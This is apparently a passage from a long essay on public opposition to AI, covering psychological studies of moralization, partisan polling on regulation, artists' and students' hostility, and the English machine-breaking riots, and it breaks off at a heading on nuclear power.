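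In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found even higher shares than in their earlier work, with 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France opposing such food regardless of the consequences. These people were more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, and they wanted stricter rules. Even a small group like this could strongly influence policy.

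### The study of AI

Inbar, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and three other psychologists then looked for the same signs in opposition to AI. Their working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports four studies.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 in Study 1. Headlines about AI were about as moral in tone as headlines about genetically modified food and vaccines. Their moral tone rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and another version of the paper also mentions a surge after the launch of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. But headlines show how journalists write, and readers may think differently. Moral language can also report a consequence, as in a headline about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself.

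In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, the researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. Those who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for their views. Some of the people who mentioned water when Gallup asked about data centers may likewise have had a deeper objection, but people whose real reasons were practical would give the same kind of answer.

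The researchers also used structural equation modeling, a statistical method for finding hidden variables behind people's answers. A single variable fitted the answers about all the uses better than a separate variable for each use. People who strongly condemned AI art, for example, also tended to condemn legal AI. The researchers interpret this variable as a general moral sentiment about AI.

Study 4 brought back people from two of the surveys, one group after 75 days and the other after 573, and gave them a grading task in which it paid to use AI. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization of AI in the survey used it 42% less.

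The follow-up is the strongest part of the study because it makes it less likely that people were only venting to a pollster. Opponents gave up a benefit up to 19 months after stating their view, and AI systems had improved a great deal in that time. But the benefit was presumably small, as benefits in online studies tend to be, and the result doesn't show why people refused. They may have thought it wrong to use AI, but they may also have expected it to grade badly, found it unpleasant to use, or never learned to use it well.

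### How many people does this describe?

Most opponents held a protected value, but that finding applies only to people who opposed a use outright, and they were a minority for every use tested. The researchers call these opponents few, which is accurate where 6% opposed a use but an understatement where 44% did. In an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, even if they are loud.

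If most of the 44% who opposed the least popular use of AI were insensitive to its consequences, these absolute opponents made up between 22% and 44% of the public. The same reasoning gives between 3% and 6% for the most popular use. In Scott et al.'s sample, 46% were absolute opponents of genetic engineering, so no use of AI drew as much absolute opposition as genetic engineering did.

Even these figures may be too high for some uses. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses, and most opponents of three of them (art, companionship and legal work) disregarded risks and benefits. The exception was apparently chatbots, the use people are most likely to have tried.

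On the other hand, opposition may have grown since, and a repeat of the survey today might well find more outright opponents. The researchers had results from the 573-day follow-up by March 2026, so at least one of the surveys must date from 2024 or earlier, before hostility to AI rose. It is unclear whether the new opponents would be as absolute, since people who have only just turned against AI may have done so because of something they read or experienced.

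Absolute opponents of AI are too few to account for the majorities of 66% to 86% that want more regulation or independent safety standards. Someone who thinks AI is wrong no matter how safe it is would also not naturally want a safety standard for it.

### Do people mean "no matter how great the benefits"?

Suppose a pollster asks Irene, the bookkeeper, whether the law should forbid AI bookkeeping no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. She has heard companies promise new jobs before and doesn't believe the benefits would be great or the risks small, so she says yes. The pollster classes her with Tomas, although she would drop her opposition if the jobs survived.

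Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, objected to a study of opposition to genetically modified food. They argued that people are bad at predicting how they would feel in a world very different from their own, and that opponents who see the food as harmful can't picture a harmless version. They found no pamphlet, book or website that condemned the food while admitting it had benefits.

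Absolute answers on other topics suggest that people who care only about consequences can still say "no matter what" when the harm is vivid and no benefit comes to mind. Scott et al. also asked their respondents about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% opposed it absolutely. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, 80% of students said that no benefit could justify exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. Such exposure is wrong because it makes workers ill.

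Gray and Schein also reanalyzed Scott et al.'s data and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support for restricting the food, ahead of disgust and anger. It predicted the views of absolute opponents slightly better than those of other opponents (standardized coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41). If absolute opponents ignored consequences, their beliefs about risk should have had little to do with how strictly they wanted to regulate the food.

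Scott et al. rejected this criticism, and the reanalysis doesn't settle the matter, because causation could run the other way. Someone who finds the food repugnant may come to believe that it causes cancer. They cite research suggesting that beliefs about risk often result from existing attitudes. Both explanations would produce the same coefficients, so researchers need experiments that challenge people who give the absolute answer and measure whether they change it.

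Baron and Leshner compared absolute answers, which say that no benefit could justify an action, to agreeing that all apples are red, which people may do without thinking of a green one. In one experiment, 63 people judged eight actions, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and said whether a large enough benefit could make each acceptable. The researchers then asked some of them to write down a benefit that would justify the action, and asked the original questions again. Among people who had to think of a benefit for only half of the actions, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and stayed the same for the rest.

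The challenge led people to withdraw a minority of their absolute answers, 17 of the 51 they reconsidered across the experiment. In 16 cases, someone wrote down a benefit that would justify the action and then repeated that no benefit could. Effects were weaker in two earlier experiments. In the first, only about 10% of absolute answers changed.

Lower risks also made people more willing to approve. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, with estimates of benefit and harm from the most objective source they could think of. Some respondents said a given wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not acceptable even then. In those cases they still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 8% of the time when the chance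 of harm was one in ten. Without such an objection, the figures were 86% and 34%. Holders of these protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held," were much stricter, but they did respond to the odds.

Quantity insensitivity also depends on how preferences are measured. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports that people with protected values appeared insensitive to quantity under one method but not under another.

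Researchers could easily try this kind of challenge on opponents of AI. They could ask someone who opposes AI companions to think of a benefit that would justify them, such as fewer suicides among isolated old people, and then ask again whether the person's opposition is absolute. If a third of absolute opponents changed their answer, as in Baron and Leshner's strongest result, the share who absolutely oppose the least popular use would fall from between 22% and 44% to between 15% and 29%. This is a guess, since that result comes from a few dozen people, most of them students, who answered questions about fish and forests.

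Thinking of a counterexample is also different from hearing an argument. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) based on their surveys, reported that most absolute opponents of genetically engineered food kept their view after reading one argument. Between 9% and 31% changed their minds, depending on the argument. Answering the moral objection worked best, and changed more minds than reassurance about safety.

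### One attitude or a hundred judgments?

In Heterodox Academy's talk summary *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht draws a strong conclusion from the studies of AI. He argues that practical worry can't explain why people resist AI across such different uses, and that moralization leads people to ignore evidence. His argument relies heavily on the claim that a single variable lies behind people's answers.

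One variable can summarize which people are more hostile to AI even if each of them thinks about every use separately. Similarly, students who do well in history tend to do well in chemistry, so one variable, such as diligence, can summarize much of the difference between students, even though the exams differ and teachers grade what each student writes. The variable that summarizes hostility to AI need not be moral. Someone who distrusts technology companies will expect harm from AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions, and will oppose all three for instrumental reasons.

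Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, compared uses of AI rather than people. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences, and showed 12 of them to each of 589 Americans. For each one, participants marked whether it was risky, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability. Then they rated how acceptable it was on a scale from 1 to 7.

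Average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and the five qualities predicted 91% of the variation between uses. To avoid overstating the model's accuracy, the researchers predicted each use's rating with a formula fitted to the other 99. If people condemned AI as such, all the uses would have received similarly low ratings. Americans evidently distinguish between uses, and do so fairly predictably.

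Risk and benefit are both consequences, so this seems to support an instrumental account. But the model also includes unnaturalness and dishonesty, which are the reasons Tomas would object to a machine that writes condolence letters. Reduced accountability could worry either of them. Irene might expect more mistakes if nobody has to answer for them, while Tomas might think a person ought to answer for a decision however well it turns out.

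The method probably makes the fit look better than it is. Participants ticked the qualities just before they rated the same uses, so they may have tried to be consistent, and someone who already disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues anticipated this second problem, so they also calculated each quality separately for people who found a use acceptable and people who didn't, then averaged the two to keep the balance of opinion from driving the scores.

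The figure of 91% also describes averages over about 70 people per use. Only 37% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between the uses, so the five qualities, averaged over the public, can account for about a third of the variation in individual ratings (91% of 37%). The rest reflects chance and differences between people. Some people are surely more hostile than others to every use of AI, as the single variable implies. Both results can be true, because how harshly people judge a use of AI depends on both its qualities and their general attitude to AI.

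People who had used AI more also found its uses more acceptable, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the five qualities explained why. This fits the British experiment in which people who tried ChatGPT became a little more positive about AI. Learning more about AI therefore seems to change the opinions of much of the public, although outright opponents are the least likely to try it.

### When refusing to trade is reasonable

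Many convictions that people admire don't depend on consequences. Someone can oppose slavery without considering its economic effects, and nobody accuses them of ignoring evidence. Objections to some uses of AI can work the same way. If a defendant has a right to be sentenced by a person who can explain the sentence and answer for it, showing that an algorithm makes fewer errors would not answer the objection to using one. In her August essay, Oldemburgo de Mello grants that an absolute stance on AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

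Her question is fair to ask of someone who rejects every use of AI and gives a new practical reason whenever an old one fails. It has less force against someone who can name the principle at stake and the uses that violate it. The survey statements don't distinguish between these two people. They also leave out a common position between absolutism and judging only by outcomes. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a German study, points out that absolutism is an extreme view, and that most moral theories that reject judging only by outcomes still give outcomes some weight. A person may think it seriously wrong for an algorithm to sentence people and still accept it in an emergency when no judge is available.

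People who know about AI can also have moral objections to it. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, a survey of future engineers, 40% had a moral objection to some AI or robotics technology and 31% had none. They were mostly worried about machines making decisions on their own in war, criminal justice and health care. Some of these objections may be about consequences, since a mistake in any of those fields can kill someone or put the wrong person in prison.

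War is the best place to see whether a principled objection spreads to other uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, whom Ipsos interviewed in January 2026. The survey asked about three lethal and three non-lethal military uses. In each set of three, AI advised a human in one use, acted with a human involved in another, and acted alone in the third. The survey also measured whether people thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions, whatever the military advantage.

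In every country, people gave the least support to AI that uses lethal force entirely on its own. Those who held the principle were more likely to oppose this use, but the principle did little to explain support for military AI in general.

Some attitudes did carry over from one use of AI to another. The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general, followed by how hawkish they were on foreign policy. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also found a general attitude to AI, but in this survey it took the form of a belief about its benefits. That belief could still reflect a moral sentiment, because people who find AI repugnant may also deny that it does any good.

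People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that some respondents may see dangerous technology as something their own country must have. The same fear could lead one voter to support a ban and another to support an arms race, so campaigners can't assume that a frightened public will want restraint.

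## Has opposition to AI become a badge of party or group?

If many opponents of AI are like Priya the illustrator, who takes her view from the people she admires, hostility to AI could spread or collapse quickly, depending on what their groups do. Two lines of research, one on party loyalty and the other on beliefs about matters of fact, explain how groups shape their members' views.

### How a group can shape an opinion

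In 2015 the political scientists Leonie Huddy, Lilliana Mason and Lene Aarøe compared two accounts of why Americans actively support a party. In the instrumental account, a party is a tool for getting policies, so people with the strongest views on policy should do the most for it. In the expressive account, people support a party much as they support a team. They first come to think of the party as "we", and its standing then becomes part of their own, so the threat of losing an election makes them angry and the prospect of winning makes them enthusiastic. Those emotions lead them to give money, argue and campaign.

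Huddy and her colleagues found that identification with a party predicted campaign activity better than strong views on important issues did. In their experiments, strongly attached partisans reacted more emotionally than weaker ones to messages that their side would win or lose. People with strong views on issues reacted no more emotionally than others.

If AI became a team issue in this sense, people would adopt their party's position on it out of loyalty. Their views would shift when the party gained power or its leaders changed their position, even if nothing about AI had changed.

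One person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, just as one vote has almost no effect on a state election. But a person who holds a belief that friends and colleagues find shameful can lose their respect. People therefore have a reason to hold the factual beliefs their group holds, and they look harder for flaws in evidence against those beliefs. The legal scholar Dan Kahan called this identity-protective reasoning. It resembles Caplan's rational irrationality, except that the reward for the belief comes from the group.

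In Kahan's best-known experiment, he and three colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers. Some people read that it gave the results of a skin cream trial, and others that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream table correctly more often. They interpreted the gun table correctly mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so political disagreement about it was greatest among the people best with numbers. Replications have had mixed results on whether skill with numbers makes this bias worse.

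Identity-protective reasoning about AI would make supporters of different parties disagree about facts, such as whether AI is reducing employment, and the disagreement would perhaps be widest among the best informed. A gap on policy alone would be weaker evidence of such reasoning, because two people who expect the same harm can disagree about whether a government can prevent it.

### How far apart are the parties?

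In Navigator Research's October survey, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation of AI. If Democrats had answered like Republicans and independents, overall support would have fallen from 66% to between 56% and 61%. Democratic loyalty can therefore have added a few points to the majority, but there would have been a majority without it.

Other polls from the autumn show wider gaps between the parties. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties differed most on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans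 called them very serious.

Before 2025, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, trace how the two parties converged. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the parties trading places on confidence in the government. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence for the most recent months, because nearly the same people answered the same questions twice.

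| Question | Earlier survey (Democrats / Republicans) | Later survey (Democrats / Republicans) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: 46% / 59% | June 2025: 51% / 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: 54% / 70% | February 2026: 74% / 61% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: 59% / 60% | February 2026: 65% / 53% | Pew Research Center |
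| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring 2026: 77% / 53% | Summer 2026: 80% / 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Spring 2026: 57% / 39% | Summer 2026: 69% / 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The partisan gap opened between 2023 and early 2026, and there is no sign that it widened between spring and summer. On both Annenberg questions it shrank by two or three points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Republican opposition to local data centers rose 15 points in those four months, slightly more than Democratic opposition did, even though the president has resisted slowing AI down.

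Opinion before 2026 looks more like party loyalty. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed ahead. It suggests that people may like a powerful technology better when their own party holds power. The date matters because Trump had won the election but had not yet taken office or changed any policy. Attitudes to companies later moved the same way. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But The Washington Times (2026) puts the party gap for Anthropic at only one point.

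A change of government also gives people real information. A Democrat who expects the Trump administration to leave AI companies alone has good reason to trust those companies less, even before the inauguration. In the spring of 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union. Both groups were judging who was in charge, as someone who cared only about outcomes would also do.

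### Do the parties disagree about the facts?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked how AI would affect particular areas of life over the next ten years. Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect harm to the environment (58% against 37%). The gap was 16 points for employment, 14 for household utility costs, and nine for both privacy and children's safety online. There was no gap on medical research, which 57% of each party expected AI to help.

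So the parties disagree most about AI where they already disagreed about something else. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Britain by comparing the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. On a scale from −3 to +3, the right was 0.8 points more favorable to using AI to decide welfare claims and 0.7 points more favorable to facial recognition by police. The two groups were almost equally favorable to using AI to read cancer scans, and equally favorable to driverless cars. They also supported regulation equally. The results in both countries fit the prediction, from the study that Dolan summarizes, that AI will become part of existing party conflicts.

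Either identity-protective reasoning or ordinary inference could produce this pattern. A person who already thinks that big industrial projects pollute will expect data centers to pollute, without considering what friends would say.

The gap in personal worry is harder to explain. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Occupation may be part of the reason, since *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup data, found that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI. But more and less exposed workers differ little in how much they fear for their jobs, so occupation is unlikely to account for all 18 points. Party may also affect worry about AI through views of the economy. Americans tend to be gloomier about the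 economy when the other party holds the White House, and Navigator Research found that 49% of economically anxious people were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of economically confident people.

If opposing AI were a Democratic badge, we might also expect Democrats to avoid using it, but Democratic workers don't. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, a difference that disappeared after the researchers adjusted for education. There is a hint of avoidance among Democratic federal policymakers. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 13% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans in this group avoid AI in their daily work.

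At least among local officials, party matters more for views on regulating AI than for expectations of its effects. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. The gap on whether to regulate AI at all then halved, from 32 points to 16, as Republican support rose from 43% to 68% after ChatGPT's release. One new product would be unlikely to shift opinion this much if views on regulation were already firmly tied to party.

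### What happens when a question names a side

The spring Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is nearly three times the survey's 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little. The comparison exaggerates how partisan opinion on AI is, because naming two politicians invites people to rate the politicians. Even so, AI produced the smallest gap of the eight issues, while immigration, inflation and the economy produced gaps of 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI.

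It is also hard to express party loyalty through a view on AI when it is unclear where the parties stand. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

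Most Republican voters have not followed Trump in opposing AI regulation. The White House came out against it in the summer of 2025. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey, published soon afterwards, that presented the argument that regulation would harm innovation. Many respondents found it persuasive, yet majorities of both parties still favored five proposals then before Congress. In May 2026, ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 81% of 750 Republican voters would let the government delay the release of a dangerous AI system. However, ARI is an advocacy group that wants AI rules, and its question described a serious threat that national security experts had already confirmed, which made it easy to say yes.

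Experiments that attach a party to an AI position are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) told Democrats and Republicans that one party or the other had used AI to deceive voters. This increased support for strict rules, including a ban on developing AI, but did not significantly lower opinions of the party responsible. People seem to have blamed the technology, though a party's opponents may already have thought too poorly of it for their opinion to fall much. Neither this study nor the Politico poll, in which views of a data center shifted when the question mentioned Trump, shows how people would respond if a leader they trust endorsed or rejected a particular AI law.

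Studies of other issues suggest that party cues matter less than people often assume. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that real news stories about the parties' positions barely changed people's policy views, although earlier experiments with invented material often found strong effects. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) found that people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Party loyalty should therefore affect opinions about a specific proposal, such as independent safety tests, less than opinions about "regulating AI" in general.

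AI could still become a partisan issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of 129 state legislators and studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to identify four triggers: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools each party prefers, the outside groups that take part, and the policy area a bill falls under. Rival definitions may already be having an effect. In a September Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead. People who define the problem as a race with China can share others' fears about AI and still oppose slowing it down.

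### Artists, students and opponents of the powerful

Opposition to AI looks more like a badge of membership among artists than in either party. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, cite a study from this year in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. Differences between occupations are usually much smaller. The artists who answered may have been those with the strongest feelings, but some of them were also giving something up by refusing, since artists in the video game industry report that employers force them to use AI.

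Artists also have practical grievances. Illustrators, costume designers and animators report losing work, and AI companies trained their models on artists' pictures without permission. Researchers could separate these grievances from identity by surveying artists whose income is safe, such as tenured professors of painting. If they are just as hostile to AI as other artists, income is not the main reason.

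Groups also police their members. Luccioni and LaCroix describe amateur detectives who search novels for signs of AI, and authors who lost book deals, prizes or jobs because they were suspected of using it. Black and other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately, as have newcomers without a recognizable style. Some of the unanimity may therefore come from the social pressure that Hamlin and Jennings described.

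American students booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies this year. Booing in a crowd is easy and shows classmates whose side one is on, so it fits an identity motive well. But in private surveys, young people's answers are similar to those of other age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of people in their thirties and forties and 59% of those over 64. Young adults were the least concerned group in 2021 and have mostly caught up. They have also grown more pessimistic about jobs, so a graduate who booed may have been thinking about the job market.

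The evidence on religion is thin. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with one by Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI. The three statements differed, so voters may have been responding to the content rather than the speaker. Showing Catholics the pope's statement with and without his name would test whether they agree with it more because it comes from the pope.

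Distrust of powerful companies cuts across party lines. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of AI, and Cervantes (2026), in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, describes his proposal for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff, in *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, built a scale from Americans' attitudes to social media, AI and modern life. These attitudes correlated closely enough to form one general orientation against technology. That orientation predicted people's views on technology policy and their support for confrontational action against technology companies.

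That orientation may not be an identity. People can score high on the scale without knowing one another or having a name for what they share, and much of what they share may be a judgment about how companies behave. Americans also do not reject every kind of elite. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, more than chose any other option.

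### Insults, and the people who use AI

Opponents of AI have also developed a vocabulary. "Slop" is mainly a complaint about low-quality text or pictures made by AI. "Clanker", a word that soldiers in the *Star Wars* films and series use for robots, became a popular insult for AI systems in 2025. It doesn't identify any fault in a machine, so it comes closer to a pure badge. But Senator Ruben Gallego used it in 2025 for a practical purpose, to promote a bill that would help callers to customer service lines reach a human.

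In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published four experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, on how people judge workers who use AI. Participants rated workers who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than workers who got other help or none. They expected colleagues to judge them this way if they used AI, and were reluctant to tell colleagues that they used it. In a hiring experiment, managers who seldom used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who did.

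The judgment behind the hiring result was mostly about effort, although we would expect the same result if AI use had begun to mark a group and each side favored its own members. The judgment would apply equally to somebody who copied a colleague's work, and it weakened when AI was clearly useful for the job. A manager who thinks AI users are lazy is making a prediction about an employee, perhaps a wrong one, and needn't be taking a stand on AI.

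### What does "F\*ck AI" refer to?

Luccioni and LaCroix, whose November 2026 paper takes its title from graffiti, argue that "AI" names no single thing. People use the word for mathematical methods, particular models, apps, research programs, data centers, and future machines that may never exist, and they switch between these meanings without noticing. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras, and figures for the water that chatbots use. Vandals in Montréal marked the walls of Mila, a research institute, with a call to burn data centers.

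Luccioni and LaCroix argue that such protest backfires. When people treat many products as one powerful being, they lose sight of the managers who decided to build and sell each one. They also help AI companies, whose leaders gain investment and influence by describing their products as almost too powerful to control. Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic, a term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm done. The term fits only if the harm is small, and nobody can yet measure the harm from the more capable systems that many of the protesters fear. Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that laws aimed at "AI" in general are bound to fail, but their paper mentions a counterexample. Since August, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do so.

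Their point about meaning suggests why opposition to AI might work well as a badge. An animator who has lost commissions, a farmer worried about his well and a student who fears human extinction can all wear the same vague slogan against AI without finding out whether they agree about anything else, and no new fact can refute it. A slogan such as "no algorithms in parole hearings" would commit its wearer to a claim that somebody could check, and would attract fewer people. Luccioni and LaCroix note that panics tend to strengthen solidarity within a group by giving it a common enemy, and a vaguely defined enemy can do this for a large group.

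But people who use a vague word may still have precise complaints. Someone who says they hate the town council may have justified complaints about potholes, parking fines and the closed library. The posters that Luccioni and LaCroix describe each make a specific objection. Opponents of AI also did not choose the vague label. Companies attach it to products as different as search engines and image generators, and a few of those companies also build the chatbots, run the data centers and lay off the staff. Eriksson and colleagues also found that most people judge different uses of AI very differently.

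An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that both a huge language model and a small, efficient program can help detect breast cancer. Researchers could describe the small program to people who like the slogan, calling it "AI" for half of them and "statistical software" for the rest. People who object to water use, lost jobs and copied pictures should accept the program under either name, while people whose opposition is a badge should reject it more often when it is called AI. Among the general public, the label alone probably puts few people off, because only 14% rejected AI altogether in Quinnipiac's question about medical scans.

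## How did earlier movements against technologies fare?

Polls can show what people think of AI now, but not whether they will still care in ten years. Enough time has passed to see whether earlier movements against technologies succeeded, faded or did both. English workers broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and later movements fought nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetically modified food. These movements had different motives and led to different rules.

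### Machine breakers in England

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers who used machines for a living, though people now call anyone who dislikes technology a Luddite. Between 1811 and 1817, they broke machines in the English Midlands and North in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes their objections. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire worked on knitting frames themselves, but they broke the wide frames that employers used for cheap material, which workers then cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. They also resented employers who hired people without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. Both practices pushed down their wages.

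In *The machine breakers*, the historian Hobsbawm (1952) described much machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages could hardly organize a strike, but most rented their frames from employers, so breaking the frames stopped the work and cost the employer money. Workers also chose their targets. Between 1778 and 1780, rioters in Lancashire destroyed large spinning machines that suited only factories and spared those with 24 spindles or fewer. Printers accepted power presses with little trouble because the presses did not make them worse off. All this looks instrumental, although people who wanted to make a statement against factories might have picked the same machines. Hobsbawm thought that workers were defending their freedom and dignity as well as their wages.

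The best evidence on motive comes from farm laborers. In 1830 they began setting fires and breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

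Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys for threshing machines and matched the machines to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one. This comparison could mislead because farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, and something else might have brought both machines and riots to the same places.

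Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew mostly on light soils. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and about half as many riots. Riots did not affect which soil a parish had, and clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830. The results would still be misleading if wheat parishes had some other reason to riot that year, such as the poor harvest.

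Machines also had more effect on rioting where laborers had more to lose. The effect was about a third as large in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a laborer could find other work, as in parishes farther away. It was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep a cow. People like Irene the bookkeeper, whose opposition depends on what happens to jobs, would produce this pattern. But about three quarters of the parishes with a machine had no riot. Parishes close to the first outbreak, in Kent, had more riots than distant ones, so the example of neighbors mattered too.

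Some employers, farmers and magistrates sympathized with the machine breakers. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small employers must have known who they were. Many of those employers feared their larger, mechanized competitors. In 1830 some farmers set out their own threshing machines for the crowd to destroy, and magistrates advised others to stop using theirs. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

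These protests did not lead to any law protecting hand work. The government used 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1830 a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities later commuted. Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to repression, some concessions from employers, lower food prices and the lifting of a wartime ban on trade with much of Europe. He describes machines as the most accessible target for wider anger. Data centers are similarly accessible now because they are the part of AI that a town can vote on.

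The farm laborers may have achieved more. They soon lost the wage increases they had won, but Hobsbawm reports that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, also found that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. Their 2020 article leaves that finding out, so it may not have held up. Caprettini and Voth note that the riots ushered in a period of political reform. Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, though not to the laborers who had rioted.

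### Nuclear power

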